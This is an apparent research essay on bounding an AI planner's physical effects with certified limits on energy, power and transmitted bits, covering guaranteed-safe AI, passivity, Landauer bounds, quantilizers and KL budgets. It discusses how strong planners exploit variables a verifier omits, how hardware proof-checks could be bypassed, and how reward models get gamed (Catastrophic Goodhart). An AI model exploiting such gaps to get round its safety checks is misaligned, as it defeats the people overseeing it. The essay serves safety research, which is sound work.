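# Bounding an AI planner's effects through physical limits on energy and information

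## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Physical limits on a machine are caps on quantities such as the energy it can deliver, the force and speed of its motors, or the number of bits it can send. Fuses and speed governors are old examples. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using such caps as a backstop to mathematical proofs that an AI system's plans are safe. Such a proof holds for a description of the world, and every description leaves something out. A cap on energy, if the engineers have set it up correctly, also holds for whatever the description leaves out. The difficulty is finding a cap low enough to rule out a harm but high enough for the machine to do its job.

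Suppose an AI planner, a program that searches for a sequence of movements that reaches a goal, has to make a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory carry sixty vials from a rack to a weighing station as fast as it can. The engineers have modelled the bench, including positions, speeds, grip forces and the level of liquid in each vial. They have forbidden collisions, spills and any force on glass above a set value. A checking program correctly proves that the plan breaks none of these rules. But the arm's plastic gripper slides along a plastic tray on every trip, and the rubbing leaves electric charge on the gripper. On the fortieth trip the arm passes an open flask of solvent, a spark jumps, and the vapour catches fire. Charge was an omitted variable, a real quantity that the model does not contain.

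### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) generalized this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and named its parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

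In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. Because the world model returns a set, a modeller who cannot predict how a technician will move can include every possible movement, and the verifier then has to check the plan against each of them.

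The robot arm fails the third criterion of their Definition 3.1, which requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. These effects should be "if feasible conservatively overapproximated", which means the model should allow for everything that can happen and possibly more. Nobody can check this criterion from inside the model. An engineer can confirm that the model includes every effect on a list, but the people who forgot the charge also wrote the list and may have left other effects off it.

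One answer is to start from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, no model at all, to Level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 4 models are formally verified to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical law. Such an abstraction matches each real state to one or more simplified states and has its own rule for which states can follow which. It is sound if every step that reality can take corresponds to a step that the rule allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious, chiefly because of the computation it would need.

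A sound abstraction does not have to be detailed, though, and the proposal to certify coarse limits depends on this. A model could replace the whole laboratory with one number, the energy that the arm has delivered since the start, and one rule, that this number grows by at most a fixed number of joules each second. If the power supply cannot exceed that rate, the abstraction is sound. The model can leave out charge because the motors did the work that separated it, so the total already includes the energy of the spark. However, such a model predicts almost nothing else about the laboratory.

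### Why a strong planner tends to find the gap

Omitted variables are a greater worry because harmful plans are often more common among the plans a planner picks than among all the plans it could pick. Suppose that ten thousand candidate plans pass the verifier and the planner ranks them by speed. Lifting the gripper clear of the tray takes time, which the model includes. Rubbing it along the tray builds up charge, which the model omits, so the plans that rub rank higher. A planner that tries five plans may never come across one of these, but a planner that tries a million will find the fastest and rank it first, even though it has no representation of electricity. The verifier doesn't prevent this, because it removes only plans that are dangerous in the model.

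The planner tends toward a harm missing from its score only when causing that harm improves the score. If charge had nothing to do with speed, the planner would run into the harm no more often than by chance.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a strong planner needs a more accurate specification than a weak one, because a stand-in for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises against it. In a forum exchange in August 2024, Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, described a harder case, in which a powerful adversary deliberately looks for weaknesses in the design model. His example was Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. In the digital model of a chip, reading one memory cell does not affect its neighbours, but in the physical chip, reading certain cells repeatedly can flip nearby bits. Attackers have used this to extract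 cryptographic keys.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include model uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of a thousand steps with ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. The bound ε must hold for the steps that the planner selects, which is a much stronger requirement than holding for steps drawn at random. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but it does not mean that the verifier would have such a model.

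### Energy, information and two kinds of bound

Energy is measured in joules, and one joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple one metre. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts, or joules per second. An energy budget limits the total energy directly, whereas a power cap limits it only if the time is also fixed. For example, a 100-watt motor can deliver 6,000 joules in a minute and 360,000 in an hour.

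A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A system limited to n bits can send at most 2ⁿ different messages, so a ten-bit cap allows at most 1,024. Bandwidth strictly means the width of the band of frequencies a channel uses, in hertz, but in everyday computing it means a rate in bits per second. The greatest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably is called its channel capacity.

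A bound is sound if the true value never exceeds it, and tight if it also lies close to the largest value that can occur. Omohundro gives an example of a bound that is sound but loose. For x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. The simplest form of interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, treats the two x's as if they could differ and returns the range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into halves narrows the result to the range from −½ to ½, and finer splits narrow it further but take more computation.

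Physical limits work in much the same way. A power supply that cannot deliver more than 2.3 kilowatts limits the robot arm to about 8.3 million joules an hour. This bound is sound, but it rules out very little that could go wrong in a laboratory.

Soundness can also be relative to a model. Level 9 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers is a sound bound on the probability of failure, but the bound is still proved within the world model. A limit meant to catch variables the model omits has to be sound in the laboratory itself, and someone has to establish that by inspecting cables, motors and batteries.

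### The test a limit has to pass

Whether a limit is useful depends on two quantities. The task requirement, R, is the least energy, power or number of bits with which a useful plan can succeed. The harm threshold, H, is the least amount that can cause the harm in question. A proved limit B excludes the harm if B is less than H, and it allows a useful plan if B is at least R. Both conditions can hold only if R is less than H.

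Suppose a robot arm has to lift sixty 50-gram vials by 30 centimetres. Each lift takes about 0.15 joules, so the job takes about 9. The accident to prevent is the arm toppling a 40-kilogram centrifuge, which takes about 20 joules because its centre of gravity has to rise 5 centimetres before it goes over. A budget of 10 joules for the whole job allows the lifts and rules out the accident, whatever the planner's model omits, as long as no energy reaches the centrifuge from anywhere else. These figures leave out the work of moving the arm itself, which may well be larger than the work of lifting the vials. A budget that covered it could also be enough to topple the centrifuge.

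The answer is different for the fire, which an energy budget can't prevent. An object the size of a gripper, with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and charged to 10,000 volts, holds 5 thousandths of a joule. Many solvent vapours, mixed with air in the worst proportion, ignite from about a quarter of a thousandth of a joule. Lifting a vial once takes about six hundred times that ignition energy. Any energy budget that permits the lift therefore also permits the spark, which is enough to start the fire because the heat comes from the solvent (the objection from small triggers). The engineers would have to earth the gripper, which they would think to do only if they knew about the charge.

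The harm threshold H is also a claim about the world, and it can be wrong just as a world model can. An engineer who didn't know about static sparks might assume that starting a fire takes a lit burner, set H at thousands of joules, and approve the budget of 10. A limit therefore moves some of the uncertainty from the model to H. Whether this helps depends on the harm. For the centrifuge, mechanics gives H directly, without a list of the ways an arm might push, because the 20 joules have to come from somewhere. No comparable calculation gives H for a fire. For information, the threshold can be as low as one bit, which is enough for a prearranged signal and also for a forecast of rain or no rain.

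### Who has proposed such limits, and how far they got

The idea of proving that a system stays within fixed resources predates the guaranteed-safe framework. In the slides *Design principles for safe AGI*, Omohundro (2011) listed properties to prove about a program, including that it runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources and shuts down reliably in specified conditions. He added that such proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model behind them. Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) has much the same list but concedes that early systems would need a severely restricted environment. In both, the resources seem to be mainly those of a computer.

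In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the idea to machines that act on the physical world. They propose hardware that checks a proof of compliance before a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser acts. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm impossible according to the laws of physics. One of the open challenge problems in *Provably safe systems* is to bound the error in treating a physical system as a computation, and to turn that error into practical bounds on behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro describe chips that stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which would cap computation, but they set no energy budget or bit cap for a planner.

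The August 2024 forum exchange drew more directly on physics. Critics of provable safety often point out that nobody can simulate a complicated system far into the future. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove things. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, where proving that kinetic plus potential energy stays constant limits the motion arbitrarily far ahead. He did not extend this proof from conserved energy to a robot or a planner.

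Omohundro did suggest one bound on AI systems, which concerns the validity of physics itself. He argues that known theory describes all ordinary phenomena below 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity, and that one can bound the time and energy an AI would need to get outside that region. This threshold is only about 16 billionths of a joule, but it applies to the energy of a single particle. The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring, exceeds it. Some cosmic rays do too, but Omohundro answers that an adversary would find them extremely difficult to produce. The bound passes the test by an enormous margin, since no laboratory robot needs such particles. It protects only against surprises in fundamental physics, which do not include hazards such as a static spark.

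The most direct statement of the proposal is an extended abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young 2025). Young wants hardware to bound an agent's speed, force and reach whatever the state of its software, and compares such bounds to a circuit breaker, which trips on current regardless of intent. Part of the motivation is a theorem that no specification captures all the information in an ambiguous concept such as harm. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a specification can never carry more information about a concept than the concept contains, and it carries less exactly when it leaves some cases unsettled, which is more or less the premise. Young describes the physical concepts as still in development, gives no worked certificate, and leaves for later the question of which safety parameters of existing robots are physically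 verifiable and which depend on software.

No complete certificate of this kind, with a proved limit, a harm threshold and a useful plan that fits between them, has turned up among the preprints since then, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest is *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026). For any controller behind a shield, which is a filter between an AI agent and its tools, its theorem bounds with high confidence the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The method computes this bound from logged data and the shield alone, so the bound, like a physical limit, does not depend on the controller. But the theorem assumes that every outcome that can really occur lies in a set fixed beforehand, and a spark would not be in that set. A version for worlds in which an action's effect depends slightly on history,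 as it does when charge builds up, makes the same assumption.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that capping an agent's resources makes safety decidable, but only by simulating the agent and checking each program it requests against a set of dangerous ones. The caps do not help identify a program outside the set that behaves like one in it. A physical cap avoids this problem because it does not classify behaviour. It rules out effects above a certain size, whichever program produces them, but does not restrict smaller ones.

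In robotics, the ingredients of this proposal already exist as engineering. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a design in which circuits close to the motors clamp actuators and limit thrust, whatever the higher-level software commands. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot agent with a filter on the movement of its base and lists force limits among the open problems. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety can move from software into hardware at all. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats joint and torque limits as a further layer of protection, but adds that they also determine which hazards a robot can deal with, since an arm too weak to break someone's wrist may also be too weak to pull a fallen shelf off them.

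## What the conservation of energy proves

The limit of 8.3 million joules an hour on the laboratory arm follows from its power supply, without any description of the bench. The derivation takes a few lines and also shows what the engineers still have to check about the machine.

### The energy balance

Imagine a closed surface around the robot, with its motors, battery and computer inside. Let E(t) be the energy inside the surface at time t, P(t) the power that flows in, and W the total energy that has flowed out by time T, whether as motion, heat, sound or light. Because nothing creates or destroys energy,

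W = E(0) − E(T) + ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt.

The robot cannot run its stores down past empty. If the engineers count E from that empty level, E(T) is never negative, and so

W ≤ E(0) + ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt.

The energy delivered is at most the energy stored at the start plus the energy supplied since. A robot with 30 joules in its capacitors and a 20-watt supply can deliver at most 230 joules in ten seconds.

The controller does not appear in this inequality. A neural network, a hand-written program and random noise would each move the arm differently, but the same bound applies to all of them, however capable, because W includes energy that leaves by any route. The planner's computer is also inside the surface, so the heat it gives off counts toward W.

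An omitted variable can still enter through either term on the right. P has to include every path by which energy enters the robot, not only the socket. When the arm lowers a 10-kilogram box from a two-metre shelf, the box drives the joints backwards and can put up to 196 joules into the capacitors. E(0) depends on what the engineers mean by empty. A kilogram of plastic casing releases roughly 30 million joules when it burns, more than the arm's 2.3-kilowatt supply delivers in three hours. Engineers who count only the battery and the capacitors are making an empirical assumption that the casing won't burn. The surface encloses only the robot, so the bound does not cover releasable energy already in the room, such as the chemical energy of solvent in an open flask.

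An energy budget also needs a meter and a switch. Suppose the supply can deliver 500 watts and the switch opens 20 milliseconds after the meter trips. Another 10 joules can get through in that time, and capacitors beyond the switch that hold 30 joules can still release them. To keep the total within 100 joules, the meter therefore has to trip at 60.

### A budget cut exactly to the task

Lifting 10 kilograms by one metre takes 10 × 9.8 × 1 = 98 joules. If engineers ignore the weight of the arm and set its energy budget at 98 joules, the arm can use that energy to throw the load instead. Solving ½mv² = 98 gives a speed of 4.4 metres per second, or 16 kilometres an hour.

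A smaller load doesn't help, because the mass cancels, leaving v = √(2gh). A budget that just covers lifting any object by a metre also covers throwing it at 4.4 metres per second. The planner could also use the 98 joules to throw something lighter than the load, such as a 100-gram tool, at 44 metres per second. In the earlier test, R is 98 joules and H, for an injury, is almost certainly lower, so no energy budget passes. Even if the planner performs the lift perfectly, the load will hit the floor at 4.4 metres per second if the gripper then opens.

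The lift and the throw differ in how fast they use the energy. A throw over a one-metre stroke needs about 220 watts on average and 430 at its peak, while a four-second lift needs about 25. A 25-watt cap on the power reaching the load therefore rules out that throw, but an arm with a one-metre reach could still bring the load to the same speed on 25 watts by swinging it through nearly two full circles. A speed cap of 0.25 metres per second would prevent this too, since a 10-kilogram load at that speed carries only 0.3 joules, and it would still allow the four-second lift. Neither cap limits how fast a load falls once it has left the gripper. Preventing a drop requires a separate measure, such as a gripper that stays shut when the power fails.

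An energy budget alone does not limit pressure, temperature or peak power, because each depends on how tightly the energy is concentrated. A needle with a tip of a tenth of a square millimetre, pushed with 10 newtons, exerts about a thousand atmospheres, and moving it a tenth of a millimetre at that force takes a thousandth of a joule. Limiting pressure therefore requires a cap on force and a minimum size for anything that touches the workpiece. Adding 98 joules to a kilogram of water warms it by about a fortieth of a degree, but adding them to a gram of steel heats it by about 200 degrees, enough to ignite ether vapour without a spark. Peak power depends on the last place the energy is stored before its release. A 10-watt supply can charge a capacitor with 98 joules in ten seconds, and the capacitor can release them in a millisecond, at 98,000 watts. A power cap at the plug limits only the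 average, so engineers have to put the cap after the last store.

### Dissipative systems

Control theorists have a general form of the energy balance, which Jan Willems published in 1972. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, later restated it for any quantity that flows into a system and that the system can hold. The supply rate s is the rate of flow into the system. The storage function V gives the amount that the system holds in each state x. The system is dissipative if there is such a V, never negative, for which

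V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s dt, taken from t₁ to t₂,

however the system moves between the two times. For an electrical circuit, s is the voltage across its terminals times the current, V is the energy in the capacitor and the coil, and the shortfall is the heat lost in the resistors.

A system's available storage in a given state is the most energy that can be extracted from it, and its required supply is the least energy needed to bring it from rest into that state. Willems's theory shows that, under mild conditions, every valid storage function lies between these two amounts. Suppose a robot's raised forearm holds 50 joules of gravitational energy, and friction in its gears takes 30 joules on the way up and 30 on the way down. Raising the forearm took 80 joules, and only 20 can reach the gripper as it falls. The plain energy balance limits the output to 50 joules, however much friction there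 is. Available storage gives a tighter limit of 20 joules, but that limit holds only if friction takes at least 30 joules on the way down, so greasing the gears would make it false.

The supplied quantity need not be energy. Willems treats a vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings, and adds the rule that heat flows into it only from something hotter. The vessel then can't get hotter than its hottest source, a temperature limit that no energy total could give. The limit applies only to heat flow, so friction or an electric current can take the vessel past it.

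Willems calls a system "dissipative" only if its storage is never negative, because otherwise nothing limits how much the system can give out. His counterexample is a planet orbiting the sun. The usual model treats both as points, so the planet's energy has no lowest value, and the argument that it must eventually run out of energy to give doesn't apply. A robot's energy does have a lowest value, but engineers have difficulty finding it.

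Willems's later definition bears on omitted variables because a system can qualify as dissipative without anyone listing its internal variables. The older theory requires a description of the internal state of every system, including uncertain ones, and Willems calls it awkward to assume that anyone knows the state of an uncertain system. In the later version, an observer records only what flows in and out. The system is dissipative if, along each possible history, the net outflow after any starting time stays below some finite number. Willems proves that this is equivalent to the existence of a non-negative storage. However, the definition guarantees only that a finite number exists. A certificate needs the number itself, which someone has to find by examining the system's internals or by measurement.

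### A robot touching an unknown object

A dissipative system is called passive if its supply rate is force times velocity at the point of contact. It never gives out more energy there than it held at the start plus what it has taken in. According to Hogan's MIT lecture notes *Interaction Stability*, power can flow into a passive system without limit, but can flow out only until the stored energy runs out.

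A robot plugged into the mains is not automatically passive at its gripper, because the motors can keep adding energy for as long as the supply lasts. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) distinguishes two ports, or places where power crosses the robot's boundary. Power enters from the motors at one port and passes between the robot and its surroundings at the other, the contact port. Passivity at the contact port depends on the controller, so it is a weaker foundation than the energy balance, which holds whatever the controller does. Later experiments in this report enforce passivity with energy tanks, which are running accounts of energy kept in software.

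Engineers want this property because a robot that is stable on its own can become unstable when it touches something. Hogan and Buerger (2005), in *Impedance and Interaction Control*, describe a robot of mass m with friction b that follows a target position. Its controller pushes in proportion to the current error, with strength Kₚ, and to the error accumulated so far, with strength Kᵢ. Alone, the robot is stable if Kᵢ < bKₚ/m. When it grips an object of mass mₑ, the condition becomes Kᵢ < bKₚ/(m + mₑ). If a 10-kilogram robot has Kᵢ set at half the maximum for stability on its own, it becomes unstable when it grips an object heavier than 10 kilograms. Its oscillations then grow, powered by its own energy supply. Hogan and Buerger note that most robots far outweigh what they carry, which hides the problem, and that it matters more in space or under water, where a robot can handle very large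 masses.

If the object is passive and the robot is too, with a little energy always lost, the shaking cannot grow. Let e be an outside force on the robot, v the velocity with which the robot responds, and ε a positive number that measures how strongly the robot dissipates energy. The work done by e goes partly into the robot and partly into the object. The robot absorbs at least ε∫v² dt and the object absorbs at least zero, so

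∫ e·v dt ≥ ε ∫ v² dt.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the overall size of v, the square root of ∫v² dt, is at most 1/ε times the overall size of e. A finite push therefore produces a finite response, whatever the object is made of.

The converse is that a robot which stays stable with every passive object must itself be passive. Ed Colgate and Neville Hogan proved this in 1988 for linear systems with one input and one output, by showing how to construct a passive object that destabilises any robot that is not passive. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) extended the result to nonlinear systems. It assumes that the robot's response to a given input doesn't change over time, which isn't true of a robot that learns. However, the proof needs this assumption only for the converse, so a learning robot that is strictly passive is still guaranteed to be stable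 with every passive object.

The guarantee assumes that the object exchanges energy with the robot only through the contact, as force times velocity. Khong and van der Schaft's definition also requires that, at every moment after the start, the object has absorbed at least as much energy as it has given back. This excludes an object that starts with energy to release, such as a compressed spring, although Willems's and Hogan's versions allow a finite initial store. Either version excludes another robot or a conveyor belt, because it has its own energy supply. The theorem assumes nothing about the object's mass, stiffness, number of parts or linearity, which are the details a world model is likely to get wrong.

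Khong and van der Schaft call it "not completely unreasonable" to treat an unknown environment as passive. People are a harder case because their muscles supply power. *Stability of Haptic Displays*, on devices that let a user feel virtual objects, reports that designers usually assume the user is passive, particularly for vibrations too fast for voluntary movement. The assumption doesn't cover a person who deliberately pumps energy into the arm.

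Hogan's notes prove a version for one particular controller, with more conditions. The object must be stable by itself and at rest when the robot takes hold, there can be no static friction, and the result holds only near the resting position. But it still holds if the controller has the wrong geometry for the arm, provided the errors are consistent with each other, and even if the arm touches the object with its elbow when the engineers expected the hand.

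Stability does not guarantee safety. A robot that pins someone against a wall with a steady 500 newtons is stable, and once the movement has stopped it does no work on the person, so neither passivity nor an energy budget would make it let go. A flask of solvent is also passive in Willems's sense, because it can release no more than the chemical energy it already holds.

### Staying where physics is known

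All of these bounds assume known physics. Omohundro addressed that assumption with an argument, taken from the physicist Sean Carroll, about energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond, for comparison, involves less than 10 electronvolts. Omohundro explained that Carroll chose the 10¹¹ figure because accelerators have definitively explored physics up to that energy, and that surprises beyond it would probably not matter to ordinary devices. *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) supports the premise. It reports that experiments have tested the established equations of matter and forces, which it calls the Core Theory, under far more extreme conditions than chemistry, biology, engineering or astrophysics require.

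An energy budget does not by itself keep a machine below this threshold, because it limits only the total energy of all the particles. The 98 joules for lifting a load come to about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, almost twice the energy of the most energetic cosmic-ray particle on record. A budget too small to put even one particle above the threshold would also be too small to lift a grain of rice by a millimetre. The difficulty of concentrating that much energy in one particle is what protects the domain. A useful certificate would therefore cover what the AI system can build and how long it has to build it, as well as how much energy it can use.

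Another participant in the 2024 exchange objected to the argument itself, and offered to bet at high odds that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. The objector argued that nobody can compute what the fundamental equations predict for turbulence or for most manufacturing processes, so a conflict with experiment could go unnoticed. Engineers choose approximations separately for each application, fit them to measurements, and add generous safety margins. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory would not predict the exotic kinds of ice that form under high pressure.

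A third participant replied that a new effect could hardly influence a glass of water without leaving a trace in precise measurements of single atoms. Experiments show, for example, that the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to about one part in 10²¹. This seems a convincing defence of the fundamental equations, but it does not answer the part of the objection about approximations, which matters more for a verifier. The charge on the plastic gripper is ordinary electromagnetism, yet nobody can reliably calculate from the fundamental equations how much charge two plastics will exchange when they rub.

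The objection largely doesn't apply to conservation of energy, which holds for both the atoms and the whole arm, so engineers don't need a chain of approximations to use it. They test it directly whenever they compare the energy that enters an engine with the work and heat that come out. Omohundro's exchange with the critics therefore supports the energy balance better than it supports detailed world models.

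### Energy and the search for a key

Physics gives a much wider margin in cryptography. An n-bit encryption key has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who knows no better method has to try them one at a time. Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each trial erases a single bit, trying every 128-bit key takes at least 2¹²⁸ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, or about 10¹⁸, joules.

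That is a large but not impossible amount of energy, since the world generates as much electricity in three or four days. A real attacker would need far more than the minimum, however. At a trillionth of a joule per trial, which is probably less than any existing chip needs, the search would take about as much energy as the Sun radiates in a second. For 256-bit keys, even the minimum is about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. Turning the whole mass of the Sun into energy would supply less than a billionth of that. Running the computer at the temperature of deep space would reduce the minimum only about a hundredfold.

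Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computer does not strictly have to erase anything. In principle, a reversible computer can restore its working memory by running its steps backwards, without using that minimum energy. Nobody has built one that could search keys near this scale, but 10⁵⁶ joules is not a sound bound on the energy such a machine would need.

Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, avoids this problem by counting operations. He uses Seth Lloyd's estimate that the visible universe can have performed at most 10¹²² operations since the Big Bang, which is based on a theorem that limits how fast any system can compute. That is about 2⁴⁰⁶ operations, far short of 2⁵⁰⁰, so he concludes that even the whole universe, used as a quantum computer, could not search 500 bits. This holds if each key takes at least one operation,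 but a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs only about 2ⁿᐟ² steps to find an n-bit key. For 500 bits that is 2²⁵⁰ steps, well below Lloyd's limit, so the count alone doesn't rule out the search, although building such a computer may be impossible for other reasons. The count would rule out searching for a 1,000-bit key, which would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps even with Grover's algorithm.

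Neither calculation limits an attacker who can avoid searching every possible key. No one has proved that any cipher in common use can't be broken faster than by trying every key. A key derived from a weak password may have only 2³⁰ likely values, and trying them all at Landauer's minimum takes three trillionths of a joule. An attacker who steals a copy of the key doesn't need to search at all. For example, Omohundro's post prints an 84-character sample key of about 500 bits, which any reader can copy.

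The margin is so wide because the legitimate user holds the key. Decrypting a message takes that user one trial and the attacker up to 2¹²⁸, so H is about 2¹²⁸ times R however efficient the chips are. The robot arm has no comparable advantage, because the lift and the throw start from the same 98 joules and no piece of information makes the throw take much more energy than the lift.

Tegmark and Omohundro would in effect give physical machines some of this advantage by putting a cryptographic check in front of the motors. They compare hardware that won't run without a valid proof to a law of physics, saying that breaking its rules would be as impossible as perpetual motion. The comparison is too strong, because the check works only if the chip was built correctly, and someone who can reach the wires between the check and the motor can run the motor without a key. The wide margin also applies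 only to commands that should fail the check. If a plan is safe in the world model but dangerous because of a variable the model omits, it will have a valid proof, and the hardware will carry it out.

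## What a limit on bits proves

An attacker who has been told a 128-bit key doesn't have to search for it. A hard bit cap limits how much an AI system can tell anyone, and so how far its messages can steer what happens next. Like the energy balance, this limit holds without a description of what happens afterwards.

### Counting the messages

Suppose an AI system can send one message of n bits. Let p(m) be the probability that some event, such as a fire, happens if the system sends message m. If a random number generator picked one of the 2ⁿ messages with equal chances, the event would have the probability

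p̄ = (1/2ⁿ) Σ p(m).

No term in the sum is negative, so the largest term can't exceed the whole sum, 2ⁿp̄. The best-chosen message therefore makes the event at most 2ⁿ times as probable as a random message does. This holds even for a system that knows everything about the world, because the argument applies to each possible state of the world separately, and so to the average over them.

Suppose a vault has a random nine-digit code, an AI system has read it, and a thief outside can try one code. The thief and the system have agreed beforehand which code each message stands for. A random message gives the thief one chance in a billion. Under a cap of 10 bits, the system's best message multiplies this chance by at most 1,024, to about one in a million. Under a cap of 30 bits, the factor is about 1.07 billion, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. The bound is tight in this example,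 since 30 bits are enough to spell out any nine-digit code.

The derivation makes no assumption about how a message leads to the event. The message might persuade a technician, trigger a bug in the display, or start some process that no one has modelled, and p(m) includes all of these. So the cap covers every omitted variable that acts after the message leaves the system.

The bound depends on p̄, the probability that a random message causes the event, which engineers can't easily measure. To show by trial that p̄ is below 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to send about three billion random messages without seeing the event once. In practice they have to argue for a value of p̄, and the argument depends on who or what receives the messages. If one of the 1,024 possible 10-bit messages makes a machine open the vault, p̄ is about one in a thousand and a 10-bit cap proves nothing.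 A one-bit cap also proves nothing if that bit works a button, because p̄ is then one half.

### Quantilizers

Uniformly random messages are a poor baseline for a robot, since random motor commands would make the arm thrash about. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more useful baseline in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilizers, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The baseline is a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those human operators choose. A q-quantilizer ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline, and picks one at random in proportion to its baseline probability.

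No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was. It follows that, for any cost c that is never negative,

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the baseline.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the baseline's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times. The quantilizer doesn't use the cost c to choose a plan, so the inequality also holds for costs that nobody has thought of. If one in 100,000 of the operators' own trips ends in a fire from a static spark, a 0.01-quantilizer starts a fire on at most one trip in 1,000, even if no one knew of the risk. Conversely, any planner that satisfies the inequality for every cost must keep each plan's probability within 1/q times its baseline probability, because the cost could fall on that plan alone. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of all such planners.

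With q = 2⁻ⁿ, the factor 1/q equals the factor 2ⁿ in the counting bound. The two restrictions also reduce usefulness by about the same amount. Suppose the planner and the robot share a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the baseline. About one plan in 2ⁿ on the list is in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, so the planner can identify such a plan to the robot with a number only a few bits longer than n bits.

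The earlier test, whether R is below H, now compares how rare useful plans are with how rare harmful ones are. Let u be the fraction of baseline plans that are useful and h the fraction that cause the harm. To be nearly sure of choosing a useful plan, the quantilizer needs q no larger than u. With q equal to u, the probability of harm is at most h/u. If one ordinary plan in a thousand is useful and one in a billion starts a fire, the chance of a fire is at most one in a million. If useful plans are as rare as plans that start fires, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. In bits, R is log₂(1/u) and H is log₂(1/h), so the bound is strong only when R is well below H.

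*When to use quantilization* examines which assumptions make quantilizing the best choice. Quantilizing makes sense if a plan can't turn out much better than its score but can turn out far worse. If no plan can fall short of its score by more than a known amount, either always taking the top-scoring plan or imitating the operators gives a better guarantee, depending on that amount. If engineers use a learned imitation of the operators as the baseline, the bound is relative to the imitation, and the operators' record of fires doesn't show how often the imitation would start one.

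Developers of language models already use something similar. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An event can happen only if at least one of the N answers would cause it, so its probability grows at most N-fold. A choice among 1,024 samples therefore corresponds to 10 bits. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N is optimal by one common measure if developers tune N properly, but that with a large N it tends to pick answers that exploit errors in the scorer. To fix this, Sriraman and Block penalise answers whose probability has grown by more than a set factor. The best policy under this penalty is the original model restricted to answers above a threshold score, which has the same form as a quantilizer. They prove that this policy's performance doesn't get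 worse as N grows.

### Hard caps and average budgets

Training usually relies on a looser limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they began with. The usual penalty is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q is the distribution of outputs before training and P the distribution after, it is

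D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The logarithm is the number of bits by which an output x has become more probable, and the sum is its average over the outputs that the trained model produces. A hard cap of 10 bits limits the logarithm to at most 10 for every output, whereas a relative-entropy budget of 10 bits limits only the average.

This makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under Q, and a model causes it 37 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The model uses about 28.5 bits when the event occurs and slightly less than zero when it doesn't, so the average is about 10 bits. The average budget therefore allows a probability of about 0.37, roughly 360,000 times what the hard cap allows.

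*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how badly this can turn out when the reward model makes mistakes. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The result applies when the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential function as the reward grows. Some trained model then has an arbitrarily high average reward, at a relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero, while its answers are no better than before training.

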